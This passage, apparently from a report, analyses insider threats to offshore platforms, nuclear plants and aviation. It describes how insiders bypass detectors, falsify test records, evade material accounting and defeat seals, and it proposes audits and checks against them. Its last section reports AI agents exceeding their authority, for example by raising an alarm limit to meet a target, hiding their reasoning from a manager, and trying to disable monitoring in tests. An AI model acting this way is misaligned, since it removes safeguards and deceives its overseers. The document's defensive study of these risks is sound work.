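The best-documented American case involved a former contractor, Mario Azar, who was a computer consultant for Pacific Energy Resources in Long Beach, California, until May 2008. He had helped set up the system the company used to communicate with its platforms and to detect leaks. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Upland Man Indicted for Allegedly Damaging Computer Systems* (2009), he damaged the company's systems after it declined to offer him a permanent job.

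SC Media's *Disgruntled SCADA consultant pleads guilty* reports that prosecutors said Azar received his last pay on 8 May and immediately began disabling the system. The indictment dates his unauthorised access to May and June. Computerwoche's *IT contractor indicted for sabotaging computer system* reports that he had created several user accounts while working there and allegedly used them to get back in.

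The system monitored three platforms off Huntington Beach, and a prosecution spokesman said leak detection had stopped working for a time (Packet Storm, *Feds Hacker Disabled Offshore Oil Platforms Leak Detection System*). Computerwoche's *Contractor pleads guilty to SCADA tampering* reports that the company lost control of its computer systems, which doesn't mean Azar controlled the wells. Prosecutors charged him with damaging data and computers and did not accuse him of opening valves or pumping oil.

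No oil leaked, but prosecutors put the damage at thousands of dollars. Azar pleaded guilty on 14 September 2009 to one count of damaging a computer system, which carried a maximum sentence of ten years. The court scheduled sentencing for 7 December.

Azar disabled a safeguard but did not damage a pipe, so the lack of a leak is weak evidence of how dangerous the act was. Suppose a pipeline leaks once every 50 years and its leak detection is off for a month. The chance of a leak during that month is only about 1 in 600, but if one starts, the crew may keep pumping oil into the sea until somebody sees it.

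A later spill off the same coast shows that a working detection system may not be enough. In October 2021, the San Pedro Bay Pipeline, which appears to have served the same platforms under a later owner, began to leak. The U.S. Department of Justice says employees responded to several alarms by shutting the pipeline down, but repeatedly decided there was no leak and restarted it. About 588 barrels (25,000 US gallons) escaped.

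The Los Angeles Times' *Pipeline operators agree to plead guilty in Orange County oil spill* (2022) quotes an indictment describing the crew as understaffed, tired and poorly trained on the detection system. Nobody accused the crew of sabotage, but a malicious operator could make the same decisions, and investigators might at first see only incompetence.

Checking workers at the heliport would not have stopped Azar, because he didn't need to visit a platform. On the day he left, the company needed to close every account he could use, including accounts that were not in his name.

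### Security rules for ships and platforms

The main international security rules come from the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code, which governments adopted in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. It requires ship operators to assess threats, appoint security officers and control who comes aboard. The code covers self-propelled drilling units on international voyages, but not while they are at a well. Governments decide what security to require for drilling units at a well and for fixed platforms.

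The United States did this in U.S. Coast Guard's *33 CFR Part 106*. These regulations apply to an offshore installation if it meets any of three conditions:

- It regularly has more than 150 people on board, for at least 12 hours a day over 30 days or more.
- It produces more than 100,000 barrels of oil a day.
- It produces more than 200 million cubic feet of gas a day.

Few platforms are this large. All the federal platforms off California together produced less than 100,000 barrels of oil a day in 2008, so the ones in the Azar case were almost certainly too small to qualify. The Coast Guard's security plan for each area still covers smaller installations.

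Installations above the limits need a security officer, a written assessment and a plan approved by the Coast Guard. They must restrict access to control rooms and other critical areas where appropriate. Workers need a Transportation Worker Identification Credential to go aboard without an escort. Before issuing one, the Transportation Security Administration checks the person's criminal history, immigration status and possible links to terrorism.

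Like any background check, this one would have missed Azar's grievance, which apparently arose later, when the company decided not to hire him. The rules also let some new employees enter secure areas for up to 30 days while they wait for the card, and this period can be extended by another 30 days. These employees must have passed an initial name check, and someone with a card must accompany them.

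Operators must consider a list of possible threats, including damage to the installation, smuggled weapons, attackers arriving on a visiting ship and the use of a ship as a weapon. The list does not include malicious workers, but it is open-ended, and operators must also consider "human factors" and how reliable their personnel are. An operator could therefore treat insiders as a threat without being told to.

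Another provision says that workers should not have to search each other unless security clearly requires it. This is understandable in a small crew who have to live together, but it also shows how far the rules are from treating every worker as a possible adversary. Similarly, the examples given for the required security drills are unauthorised entry, alarms and notifying the authorities. An operator could add an exercise in which an authorised technician disables something, but the rules don't require it.

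The U.S. Coast Guard's *Outer Continental Shelf Facility Security* (2003) sets out the original approach, which aimed to give owners more awareness of and control over the ships and people that interact with an installation. One objector said nobody had shown that scrutiny of personnel and cargo would prevent terrorist attacks. The Coast Guard replied that greater awareness would make incidents less likely, which is plausible, but the agency gave no figures. The objection applies even more strongly to insiders, whom the crew already know and trust.

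The U.S. Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) comes closer to addressing the Azar problem. Owners must give privileged accounts only the permissions they need, use separate credentials on critical systems and cancel credentials when somebody leaves. They must also keep a list of approved software and a map of the network. These measures help against both outsiders and insiders.

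The rule also requires secure activity logs that only privileged users can read. Those users include administrators, whose actions may need checking the most.

The rule covers only installations that already need a security plan, so small platforms like those Azar affected may be exempt. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Cyber Regulations Fact Sheet* (2025), it also excludes foreign-flagged vessels. Many drilling ships are therefore outside the rule because they sail under foreign flags. The Coast Guard plans to examine cybersecurity more closely when it inspects foreign ships, but the rule's required measures still won't apply to them.

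It is too early to measure the results. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Final Rule* (2025) gives owners until 16 July 2027 to appoint a cybersecurity officer, assess their systems and submit a plan. Reporting of cyber incidents began on 16 July 2025, and staff had to complete their first training by 12 January 2026.

Norway's Petroleum Act imposes a broader duty, requiring companies to maintain measures against deliberate attacks and have plans for dealing with them. In principle, this covers attacks by workers as well as outsiders, because the law does not distinguish between them. But it leaves companies to work out what an insider could do.

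Norwegian safety rules may be just as useful against malicious insiders. Companies have to keep barriers sufficiently independent of one another, and workers must know which barriers are out of action. An elected safety representative can stop work that poses an immediate danger to life or health. These rules exist to prevent accidents, but a representative who can stop a job without the supervisor's permission is also a check on a malicious supervisor.

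### Permits and bypassed safeguards

Offshore crews control dangerous maintenance with a permit to work. The permit describes one job, the equipment involved, the hazards and how long the permission lasts. A typical job goes like this:

1. A worker asks to repair a gas pump.
2. The person responsible for the area checks that no other job conflicts with it.
3. An operator isolates the pump, locks the valves and confirms that no gas remains.
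4. The issuer signs the permit and the work begins.
5. At the end, someone checks the equipment before an operator restarts it.

The permit-to-work procedure became much stricter after a fire on the British platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. The day shift had removed a safety valve from the pipework of one of two pumps. That night, the other pump stopped. The official inquiry concluded that the night shift probably started the first pump without knowing that its valve was missing, and gas escaped from the opening. The crew knew about planned maintenance on the pump, but the work on the valve had a separate permit.

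A permit system makes it harder for one person to open a pipe or shut down a pump without anyone asking why. But its designers were trying to prevent mistakes by forgetful and badly informed workers. A malicious supervisor could approve an unsafe job that an honest mechanic then carries out. On a small night shift, one person may be responsible for the area, the isolation and the permit.

Workload can weaken the checks further. A supervisor who spends five minutes on each of 50 permits needs more than four hours a day to review them. An insider may not have to forge anything if the supervisor is too busy to notice that two jobs together disable both pumps. Permit software can flag such combinations, as long as the people applying for permits can't change its list of dangerous combinations.

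The hazards are greater when contractors do much of the work. In November 2012, an explosion during welding killed three workers on a platform in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion was an accident, but the crew depended on several companies to confirm that the equipment was safe. The platform's owner, Black Elk, was later convicted, and the U.S. Department of Justice describes a related conviction of the contractor Wood Group PSN. Department prosecutors also pursued Wood Group over false reports of safety inspections.

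Crews need tighter control over bypasses, which stop a safety device from acting. For example, welding can set off a flame detector, so the crew may bypass the detector until the job is finished. American offshore safety rules allow temporary bypasses for start-up, maintenance or testing. Crews must bypass as few devices as possible, mark them and monitor the bypassed functions until the devices are back in service.

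Suppose a platform has three gas detectors, each with a 5% chance of missing a leak, and their failures are independent. The shutdown system acts when two of them detect gas. What happens after a bypass depends on how engineers programmed the system:

| Detectors available | Rule for shutdown | Chance of missing a leak |
|---|---|---:|
| Three | Two must detect gas | 0.7% |
| Two | Both must detect gas | 9.8% |
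| Two | Either must detect gas | 0.3% |
| One | Two must detect gas | 100% |

If one of the three detectors is bypassed and the system still needs two signals to shut the platform down, it becomes about 13 times as likely to miss a leak. If either remaining detector can trigger a shutdown, the system is less likely to miss a leak than before the bypass. But false alarms will then stop production more often, and crews tired of them may bypass more detectors.

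Offshore crews have turned off the automatic operation of safety equipment for ordinary reasons, and a saboteur who did the same could give those reasons as an excuse. The chief electronics technician on Deepwater Horizon testified that the general alarm had been set not to sound automatically, because managers did not want false alarms to wake people. On Piper Alpha, the crew had switched the fire pumps to manual start to protect divers from being sucked into the water intakes, and nobody could reach the controls when the fire began.

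Good bypass controls make that excuse harder to use. A second person can approve each bypass, the control room can display it, and the system can cancel it automatically at the end of the shift. If anyone wants it back, the next shift should ask why. A worker who fits a wire across a sensor can avoid these controls, so technicians also have to test the whole system from the sensor to the valve. Records alone are not enough, because they can be false. The EPA's *Environmental Crimes Case Bulletin* (2015) lists a prosecution over false statements about blowout preventer tests.

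### When the safety system is the target

The detectors, logic and valves that carry out an automatic shutdown form a safety instrumented system. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, grades each safety function by how often it may fail when needed. A level 2 function may fail at most once in 100 demands, and a level 3 function at most once in 1,000.

Even a short bypass can use up this allowance. Suppose a level 3 function normally fails once in 2,000 demands, a probability of 0.0005. If someone bypasses it for one 12-hour shift a year, it is unavailable for another 0.00137 of the time. This raises its total probability of failure to about 0.0019, nearly four times the normal figure and too high for level 3.

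The standard has required a security risk assessment since its second edition in 2016. Companies must identify threats to the safety system, including intentional attacks on its equipment and software. They must also estimate the consequences and decide what extra protection the system needs. Among the offshore defences, this is the clearest requirement to consider deliberate damage to a safety device. The wording is broad enough to include a malicious technician, but a company could still assess only the threat from hackers.

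The Triton attack shows why the assessment matters. In 2017, outside attackers got into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, reached its safety controllers, and installed malware designed to change how the controllers worked. Until then, most publicly known attacks on industrial plants had targeted ordinary control systems or office computers.

Each controller had three processors that compared their results. During the attack, a check between the processors failed and the system shut down part of the plant, which led investigators to the malware. The redundancy exposed the attack because the attackers made a mistake. If all three processors had run the same altered program without an error, comparing their results would not have revealed the attack.

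In 2022, American prosecutors unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, alleging that he and others had caused two emergency shutdowns at the plant. The software could also have prevented a shutdown during a real emergency, although nobody has shown that the attackers were ready to cause such an emergency.

A physical key on the controllers could have made the attack much harder. The key lets engineers change the software when it is set to "program" and blocks most changes when it is set to "run". Investigators found that staff had left it in "program". If one employee had kept the key and another had used the programming computer, changing the software would have required both of them. An alarm could also have alerted the control room whenever the key was in the wrong position.

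Triton's attackers had to get through the company's network to reach the safety controllers. An insider who maintains such controllers may already have a password, the programming computer and the key. Triton is relevant to offshore platforms because they use similar equipment, even though the plant was on land and no insider is known to have helped.

### Is there an offshore design basis threat?

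None of these offshore rules contains an equivalent of the nuclear design basis threat for insiders. They require companies to think about threats, but don't describe an adversary whom every installation must be able to defeat:

| Rules | Is an insider included? | Who decides what the insider can do? |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear rules | Yes, as "an internal threat" | The regulator, partly in secret |
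| American offshore security rules | Not by name | The operator, if it considers one |
| Norway's Petroleum Act | Yes, in principle, under "deliberate attacks" | The operator |
| IEC 61511 | Yes, in principle, under intentional attacks | The company assessing the system |

The difference is partly justified. A damaged reactor can contaminate land where many people live, while most platforms are far from towns. Putting nuclear-style guards on every small platform would also be expensive. But the Deepwater Horizon accident killed 11 people and released millions of barrels of oil, so the possible harm is large enough to justify more than a general instruction to consider threats.

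A regulator could start with one modest adversary, a control technician with valid credentials, no weapons and two weeks on board. The operator would then check whether this person could disable both gas detection and emergency shutdown. If so, the operator could put a different technician in charge of each system.

Adding staff is difficult offshore. Norwegian crews commonly work 12-hour shifts, two weeks on and four weeks off, so filling one extra post around the clock takes six people, two of whom need beds on the platform at any time. A cheaper option is to have a technician on land check every bypass and software change, using an account that can read the settings but can't alter them.

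## How is a hidden failure or a false record found?

Investigators usually find a hidden failure or a false record by comparing it with something that the person hiding it doesn't control, such as another team's measurement, the manufacturer's files or a repeat test of the same valve. Without such a comparison, they depend on luck or on a colleague who speaks up. An insider who stops a running pump will probably set off an alarm, but one who signs for a test that nobody carried out wants every gauge and form to look normal. Plant staff therefore have to check for this kind of deception even when nothing seems wrong.

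### Balancing the books on nuclear material

Nuclear material accounting is a formal way of looking. The operator works out how much material should be on site and subtracts what is actually there:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Staff can count sealed fuel assemblies, but they have to weigh and sample powder or liquid, and some of it always sticks to pipes and filters. The measured amount therefore rarely matches the records exactly, and the operator has to decide how large a difference is worth investigating.

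Suppose the measurement error in each monthly result has a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, and the operator investigates when more than 1.5 kg (three standard deviations) seems to be missing. Measurement error alone will cause a false alarm in about one month in 740. If a thief takes 100 g every month, the chance of an alarm rises only to about one month in 390. Lowering the alarm level to 0.5 kg would help very little, because false alarms would come about once every six months and the theft would still go unnoticed in four months out of five.

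Adding up the results over many months can expose a slow theft, but how quickly depends on where the errors come from. If they come from weighing the stock, most of them cancel, because each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock and only the first and last stocktakes affect the total. The uncertainty stays at 0.5 kg while the amount stolen keeps growing. If the errors come from measuring receipts and shipments, each month adds new ones, and the uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of months.

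| Months | Total stolen | Alarm level if errors come from stocktakes | Alarm level if errors come from receipts and shipments |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1 kg | 1.5 kg | 1.5 kg |
| 15 | 1.5 kg | 1.5 kg | 5.8 kg |
| 225 | 22.5 kg | 1.5 kg | 22.5 kg |

The theft reaches the alarm level after 15 months in the first case and almost 19 years in the second. A badly adjusted scale errs in the same direction every time, so its errors can look exactly like theft. Analysts who see a steady loss should therefore check the instruments before they accuse anyone.

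Accounting does nothing against sabotage that leaves all the material in place. But the IAEA values it for showing where each item is and whether someone authorised the work done on it, as well as the totals. The agency also advises plants to take only as much material out of locked storage as they need at one time, which limits what can go missing between checks.

### How Smirnov beat the accounts

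Leonid Smirnov, the engineer who stole uranium from the Luch plant near Moscow in 1992, kept the accounts for the material he was stealing. In *Yuri Smirnov*, a 1996 Frontline interview (the title gets his first name wrong), he said that he weighed the uranium himself. The plant expected to lose about 3% of it in spills and residues during processing. Smirnov lost less by working more neatly, so he could keep around 1% a month that the plant had already written off.

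He carried out roughly 50 to 70 g of uranium at a time between May and September, until he had 1,538 g, enriched to 90%. Nobody at the plant noticed. Police found the uranium by chance when they stopped him at a railway station with some neighbours, whom they suspected of stealing batteries. He received three years' probation.

In *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, Camp counts 25 to 30 thefts and puts the total at about 1% of the plant's material. That implies the plant held roughly 150 kg and had a loss allowance of about 4.5 kg, three times what Smirnov took, although real losses would have used up part of that allowance.

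More frequent stocktakes might not have caught Smirnov, because the plant treated an assumed loss as a measured one. Weighing and analysing the waste would have been a better check. If the books recorded 3% of the uranium as lost to waste and the waste contained only 2%, somebody would have had to explain the difference. This check works only if someone other than the thief weighs the waste. Camp thinks that a two-person rule, a stronger security culture and better physical security would probably have exposed or prevented the theft. Smirnov worked alone with the uranium, and the exits had no radiation detectors.

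Other Russian sites had similar gaps. Mytsykov (1995), in *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security*, summarised what prosecutors had found:

- One store at Luch kept finished material in unmarked containers, and staff measured the enriched uranium only at the end of the whole process.
- At Mayak, a large processing site, the accepted loss ranged from 0.08% to 0.85%. The gap between those figures is 7.7 kg for every tonne processed.
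- A storekeeper at a third site stole 5.5 kg of unenriched uranium. Nobody could establish a shortage from the records because the store had not taken an inventory.

### Seals and exit detectors

A tamper-indicating seal on a container or door should show whether anyone has opened it. Seals save a lot of work because staff don't have to reweigh a container's contents if its seal is intact. But they are weaker evidence than many people assume. According to Bunn and Sagan, the security researcher Roger Johnston studied 120 types of seal in common commercial and government use and found that all of them could be defeated without the usual inspections revealing it.

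In *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, Johnston (2001) added that sophisticated technology does not automatically make a seal more secure. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) tested 198 more seals for *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* and defeated all of those too. Price was a poor guide to quality. Simple changes to a seal or to how people used it could often improve it greatly, but users almost never made them.

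The testers were specialists looking for weaknesses, so their results show what a capable adversary could do, not how often anyone does it. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Johnston's team worked, also pointed out that one defeated seal doesn't mean the whole security programme has failed. Still, an insider may have plenty of time to practise and may know exactly how the inspectors check. A plant that relies on seals could open and weigh a few randomly chosen sealed containers, which would test both the seals and the accounts.

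Exit detectors are imperfect as well. Bunn and Sagan describe a manufacturer that gave a security expert a radioactive sample it was confident its detector would find. He carried it through undetected three times out of five. Even a detector this poor would be a serious obstacle to someone like Smirnov, because a thief who takes small amounts to avoid being noticed by the accountants has to pass the exit check many times. If each trip had an independent 60% chance of success, the chance of making 25 trips without an alarm would be about 3 in a million.

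The chances of catching a thief on repeated trips past a detector are not independent if the thief knows when the detector is off. Bunn visited a Russian institute in the mid-2000s that had two detectors in the corridor to its vault. On Thursdays, work in the building next door set off the more sensitive one, so staff switched it off. Every insider knew this and could have timed a theft for a Thursday.

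### False safety records

In the best-known falsification cases, people wanted to save time or money, not cause a disaster. These cases are still relevant to sabotage because a false record misleads honest colleagues whatever the motive, and a system that misses falsification by lazy or greedy workers will probably also miss it by malicious ones.

In 2000, Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected reactors for General Electric, told the Japanese government that Tokyo Electric Power Company had concealed damage to a steam dryer at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. The regulator did not make the affair public until August 2002, when it emerged that inspection records might be false in 29 cases at three plants, some from the 1980s. By April 2003, all 17 of the company's reactors were out of service. The problem was exposed by an outsider who had seen the equipment himself, not by a routine check. The regulator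 made things worse by letting the company learn who he was.

A new or repaired aircraft part often needs an authorised release certificate, in which an approved manufacturer or repair company declares it airworthy. AOG Technics, a British parts broker, sold 60,234 parts with forged certificates between January 2019 and July 2023, according to *R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks* (Picken, 2026). Most of AOG's trade was in parts for the CFM56, an engine used on Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s.

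AOG's director, Jose Zamora, was a supplier, not an airline insider, but an employee in the maintenance division of TAP, the Portuguese airline, helped him by emailing him about 140 apparently genuine certificates. Zamora altered and reused them, and later made his own with a graphic designer's help. TAP began buying parts from AOG in 2022 and uncovered the fraud the following year. In June 2023, while discussing the correct version of a damper with the engine's manufacturer, TAP mentioned that it had received some from AOG. The manufacturer looked at the certificate and replied that the person who had supposedly signed it was not an employee.

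Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025. On 23 February 2026, the court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison, as the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* reports. Known losses came to £39.3 million, largely because airlines had to ground aircraft and replace parts. Zamora said he believed the parts were airworthy, but the judge, Picken, found that nobody could know this because there was no genuine paperwork to check them against.

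American offshore crews must regularly pressure-test the blowout preventer, and a recorder plots the pressure on a circular chart. The Interior Department's Office of Inspector General describes a case in which government inspectors noticed suspicious test documents. The contract employee who had run the test admitted manipulating the recorder and pleaded guilty.

The inspectors in that case knew what a real record should look like. They might have missed a better fake, so we can't tell from prosecutions how common falsification is. The practice can involve several people. According to the Justice Department, five employees of the drilling company Helmerich & Payne skipped tests on six occasions in 2010, on valves that they knew or believed would leak, and gave inspectors false charts. They did it to spare the company repairs and lost drilling time. Requiring a second signature does little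 to prevent this if both signers want the rig to keep working.

In another case, the Justice Department says that Kenneth Johns and a colleague made up a test in November 2012, the day before a routine inspection. Johns signed the chart as though he had taken part in the test.

### Records the operator can't edit

The AOG case could have ended years earlier if more customers had checked their certificates against the manufacturers' records. Manufacturers have to keep copies of their certificates and give each one a unique tracking number, but apparently few customers used this independent record. The check also has to cover the whole document, because asking only whether a tracking number exists might not catch a genuine certificate whose details somebody has changed.

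In an independent inspection, a second team repeats a measurement with its own instruments instead of reading the first team's report. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, American regulators required independent companies to certify well-control equipment, according to the Associated Press (2017). This is better than letting a crew certify its own work, but the company still has a reason to please the customer who pays it. A regulator could reduce that pressure by choosing the inspector itself, or by sending its own staff to watch some tests without warning.

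A protected recorder gives investigators evidence that the operator cannot rewrite. An aircraft's flight recorders, for example, store the pilots' actions in a crash-resistant unit. But the operator may still be able to switch the recorder off. On SilkAir flight 185, the voice recorder stopped about six minutes before the data recorder, and both stopped before the final dive. Investigators never established why. Sending data off the aircraft as it is produced would preserve more evidence and let someone on the ground notice when the data stops.

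On a computer, each log entry can include a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so the system also has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to someone the administrator doesn't control.

None of this helps if the recorder receives false information. In the Inspector General's case, the employee interfered with the recording device, and Smirnov could enter whatever weight he liked. Investigators therefore need records of different things. If a technician claims to have run a pump for an hour on Tuesday, the electricity meter should show the extra load and the door log should show the technician entering the room. To fake the test, the technician would have to fake three records, two of which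 may belong to other departments.

Reviewers can also detect forged records from patterns in the data. In 1999, quality control staff at the Sellafield nuclear site in England noticed that measurements for different batches of fuel pellets looked too similar. Workers had been copying figures from earlier batches to avoid a tedious manual check. A computer can search for such repeats, although a forger who knows about the search can invent new numbers instead.

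### Random audits

Nobody can repeat every test, but a random sample is surprisingly effective against habitual deceit. If auditors check a fraction f of a large set of records, and k of the records are false, the chance of checking at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

Checking 5% of the records when 20 are false gives 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

| False records | Chance of finding at least one by checking 5% | By checking 10% |
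|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% |
| 60 | 95% | 99.8% |

In the AOG case, 211 invoices covered parts with false certificates. If customers had sent a random 1% of their certificates to the supposed issuers for verification, they would have had about an 88% chance of catching at least one forgery, counting each invoice as one certificate. The fraud was so expensive for the industry that these checks would probably have been worth the money.

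The top row of the table is less encouraging. A saboteur may need only one false record, perhaps for the valve they have just disabled. Auditors can improve their chances of finding it by checking every record for the most important safety equipment and sampling the rest.

The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every false record they check. If they spot only half, the 64% falls to 40%. Checking that every box on a form is signed will miss most deliberate lies, so auditors should retest the valve. The person whose work is under review must not choose the sample or know it in advance. The retest should come soon after the original test, because a valve that fails six months later may have worn out in the meantime.

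### Punishing deceit without punishing honesty

A technician who has forgotten to run a test can admit it or make up a result. Suppose admitting it means losing a $1,000 bonus, and being caught lying costs $10,000. If only 5% of lies are discovered, lying costs $500 on average, so the technician is better off making up the result. The plant could change this by catching more than 10% of lies, raising the penalty above $20,000, or cutting the bonus lost for admitting the mistake to less than $500. The last option may be the cheapest. People don't make these decisions purely by calculation, but pilots who hide illness face much the same choice.

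Aviation has tried to encourage people to report their mistakes by protecting them from punishment. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not fine them or suspend their licence for it. The protection does not cover deliberate violations or crimes. European law similarly protects people who report honest mistakes, but not those responsible for wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

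The American offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), puts more emphasis on prosecution. After one conviction, it said it would work to hold people accountable if they falsify records of critical safety equipment. The sentences have been light. Johns received two years' probation, and Race Addington, a supervisor convicted over false test records on the same platform, received one year's probation and 40 hours of community service, according to the Justice Department's *Man Sentenced for False Statements in Relation to Blowout Preventer Testing*. Even light sentences may deter people, because a conviction can end a career.

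Prosecuting individuals does little about the pressure they were under. The Helmerich & Payne employees expected an honest test to stop the rig. If a crew loses its bonus whenever a leaking valve halts drilling, managers in effect reward false charts, even if they never ask for them. Prosecutors charged Helmerich & Payne itself, which gives its managers a reason to change the incentives.

An insider could exploit a policy of not punishing honest mistakes, for example by closing a valve to see who notices and then reporting it as a slip. The plant can guard against this by inspecting the valve and its backups even if it doesn't punish the technician, and by keeping the report so that a third "mistake" on the same system leads to an investigation. People who report a colleague also need protection. Most importantly, their names need to be kept from the people they accuse, which the Japanese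 regulator failed to do for Sugaoka.

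## Can an AI component be an insider?

An AI component can have an insider's access, authority and knowledge, but the nuclear industry's definitions don't clearly cover software that oversteps its limits without anyone telling it to. An AI component is a machine-learning model, or an agent built on one, that advises, monitors or acts inside a larger system. An agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as searching files or running commands. In tests during 2025 and 2026, agents did things that would get a human employee investigated, though none of this happened in a reactor, cockpit or offshore platform control system.

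### Three ways AI can be involved

In the simplest case, a human insider uses AI as a tool. A technician might ask a chatbot to explain a control system that the plant had kept out of their training, which would weaken the policy of dividing knowledge among workers. The Horizon Air worker who stole an airliner in 2018 seems to have learned to fly partly from videos and computer games, and a chatbot could teach someone like him faster. The person is still the insider, so existing rules apply.

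A human insider can also tamper with an AI component, in which case the insider is still the person. For example, a plant might use a model that tracks a pump's vibration to predict when the pump will fail. An engineer could mislabel the training data so that the model treats a failing pump as healthy, replace the model, or change its instructions. This is like doctoring a pressure gauge but harder to detect, because the model may give correct answers for everything except the one pattern the engineer chose.

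Finally, an AI component can exceed its authority even when nobody has tampered with it. For example, an agent might be assigned to keep pump B running all month and have permission to adjust the pump's settings. If a vibration alarm keeps stopping the pump, the agent might raise the alarm's limit. The agent would then meet its target, but the plant would lose a safeguard that no person had decided to switch off.

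### Does the nuclear definition fit?

An AI component could easily have all three advantages that the IAEA attributes to insiders. It has access to whatever its account can reach, and the agency counts authorised remote computer access as access to a facility. Its authority consists of the commands it can issue without approval, which may include assigning work to people. Its knowledge could include every manual and maintenance record on the plant's network.

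The rest of the definition fits an AI component less well. It refers to "an individual", by which the agency clearly meant a human. A government could fix that by adding a few words, but intent is a harder problem. An honest employee with no intent to cause harm still counts as an insider, but the acts the definition names are criminal or intentional. A government can add other acts that it decides would harm nuclear security, and these could include unintended acts by software. The stricter term "insider adversary" requires awareness, intent and motivation.

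The IAEA's term "unwitting insider" would describe an AI component that follows instructions an outsider has hidden in a document. It doesn't describe the agent that raises the alarm limit, because nobody is exploiting that agent. The agent isn't clearly an insider adversary either, since it may have no motive that an investigator would recognise.

This gap may not matter much when analysts work out what could go wrong at a plant. The fault tree for two cooling pumps is the same whether a technician or a program disables them. The analysts only need to know which machines the AI component can reach, so they can add it to the list of insiders without deciding whether it has intentions. Intent matters more when the plant's operators choose a response, because a warning or the threat of prosecution may deter a person but has no obvious equivalent for software.

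### The argument for treating AI as an insider

Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer first made the case in January 2025 in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. Martin is a former head of the British agency that advises on protecting national infrastructure, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They complained that most security staff were not thinking about AI and most AI experts were not thinking about insiders.

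*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who abuses the trust placed in them and could do harm as a result. Martin and Mercer argue that this definition works equally well for AI if "entity" replaces "person". They compare human and AI insiders by how deliberate and how well hidden their actions are, whether an outsider directs them, when the problem begins and how much access they have.

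Some of these comparisons are useful. Most known human insiders became harmful after joining the organisation, and an AI component can also change after installation, because it receives new data or well-meaning developers keep editing its instructions. A component could also accumulate permissions, as employees do when they change roles, for instance if a manager grants it extra access that it needs to finish a task.

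Martin and Mercer also point out differences between AI systems and human insiders. Nobody has settled who is accountable when an AI system does harm, and most AI systems can affect physical objects only through something else, such as a control system. The second difference offers little protection on an oil platform or in a reactor, where the control system moves the valves.

They had little evidence when they wrote. Their examples included a robot that persuaded twelve others to leave their stations, and an experiment in which a model traded shares on inside information and hid its reasons from its manager. They accept that such cases have explanations that don't involve deliberate deceit.

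The following year, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made the stronger claim that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Its memorandum, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026), reduces insider risk to authorised access and actions that can damage national security, whether or not anyone intends the damage. AI models increasingly have that access, since the US military now runs them on classified networks. In research settings, they have also taken harmful actions, including sabotage and attempts to disable the systems that monitor them.

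That conclusion goes too far. Thousands of copies of one model can run at once and share the same flaw, whereas two employees who trained together still differ in many ways. Employees, unlike models, also have careers and freedom to lose. Pistillo and colleagues warn that misbehaviour in adversarial tests doesn't necessarily mean a model will misbehave in use.

Their claim that American rules have a gap is better supported. Most insider-risk programmes apply to "a person" or to "personnel". An organisation could therefore follow its rules, monitor every employee in a control room, and have no programme for the AI agent that works alongside them.

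### Does the word import human motives?

The main objection to calling AI an insider is that the word suggests human motives. People betray their employers for money, out of anger or for a cause, so investigators look for debts and grudges. An AI component has no debts, and a plant that looks for disloyalty in one may overlook a badly written instruction. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety lists avoiding personification among its principles. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) calls recent incidents "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted too literally rather than a betrayal.

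Martin and Mercer have some sympathy with this objection. They wrote in their RUSI commentary that AI systems can cause harm intentionally. They are more careful in the later paper, arguing that a misleading answer from a language model is not a sign of deceitful intent because such models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. But a defender may not need to settle whether an AI system has intent, just as a chess player can protect a queen from a computer's attack without knowing whether the computer wants to win.

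Supporters of the label can also reply that many definitions of insider threat don't require malice. In 2015, the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an American intelligence and security association, adopted a definition that covers harmful acts committed "wittingly, or unwittingly" (INSA 2015). The US government's National Insider Threat Task Force uses almost the same phrase. Under these definitions, an employee who leaks a secret by mistake is also an insider threat.

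This reply deals with malice but leaves two problems. INSA's definition still begins with "a person". It also puts carelessness and persistence in the same category, although they call for different precautions. A careless employee makes scattered mistakes, most of which other safeguards will catch. An agent that keeps trying different routes to a goal may continue until it finds one that no safeguard covers. In that respect it is more like a deliberate adversary, regardless of what is happening inside it.

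*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a narrower term, "agentic insider threat", for a component that learned the wrong goal in training and that no outsider is manipulating. The survey compares it to an employee who has absorbed a subtly wrong version of the organisation's aims, does valuable work and passes every audit. Its claim that no test before deployment can detect such a component is true only because the definition assumes correct behaviour in every test. In practice, the two most serious 2026 incidents described below both happened during tests.

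### What agents have done so far

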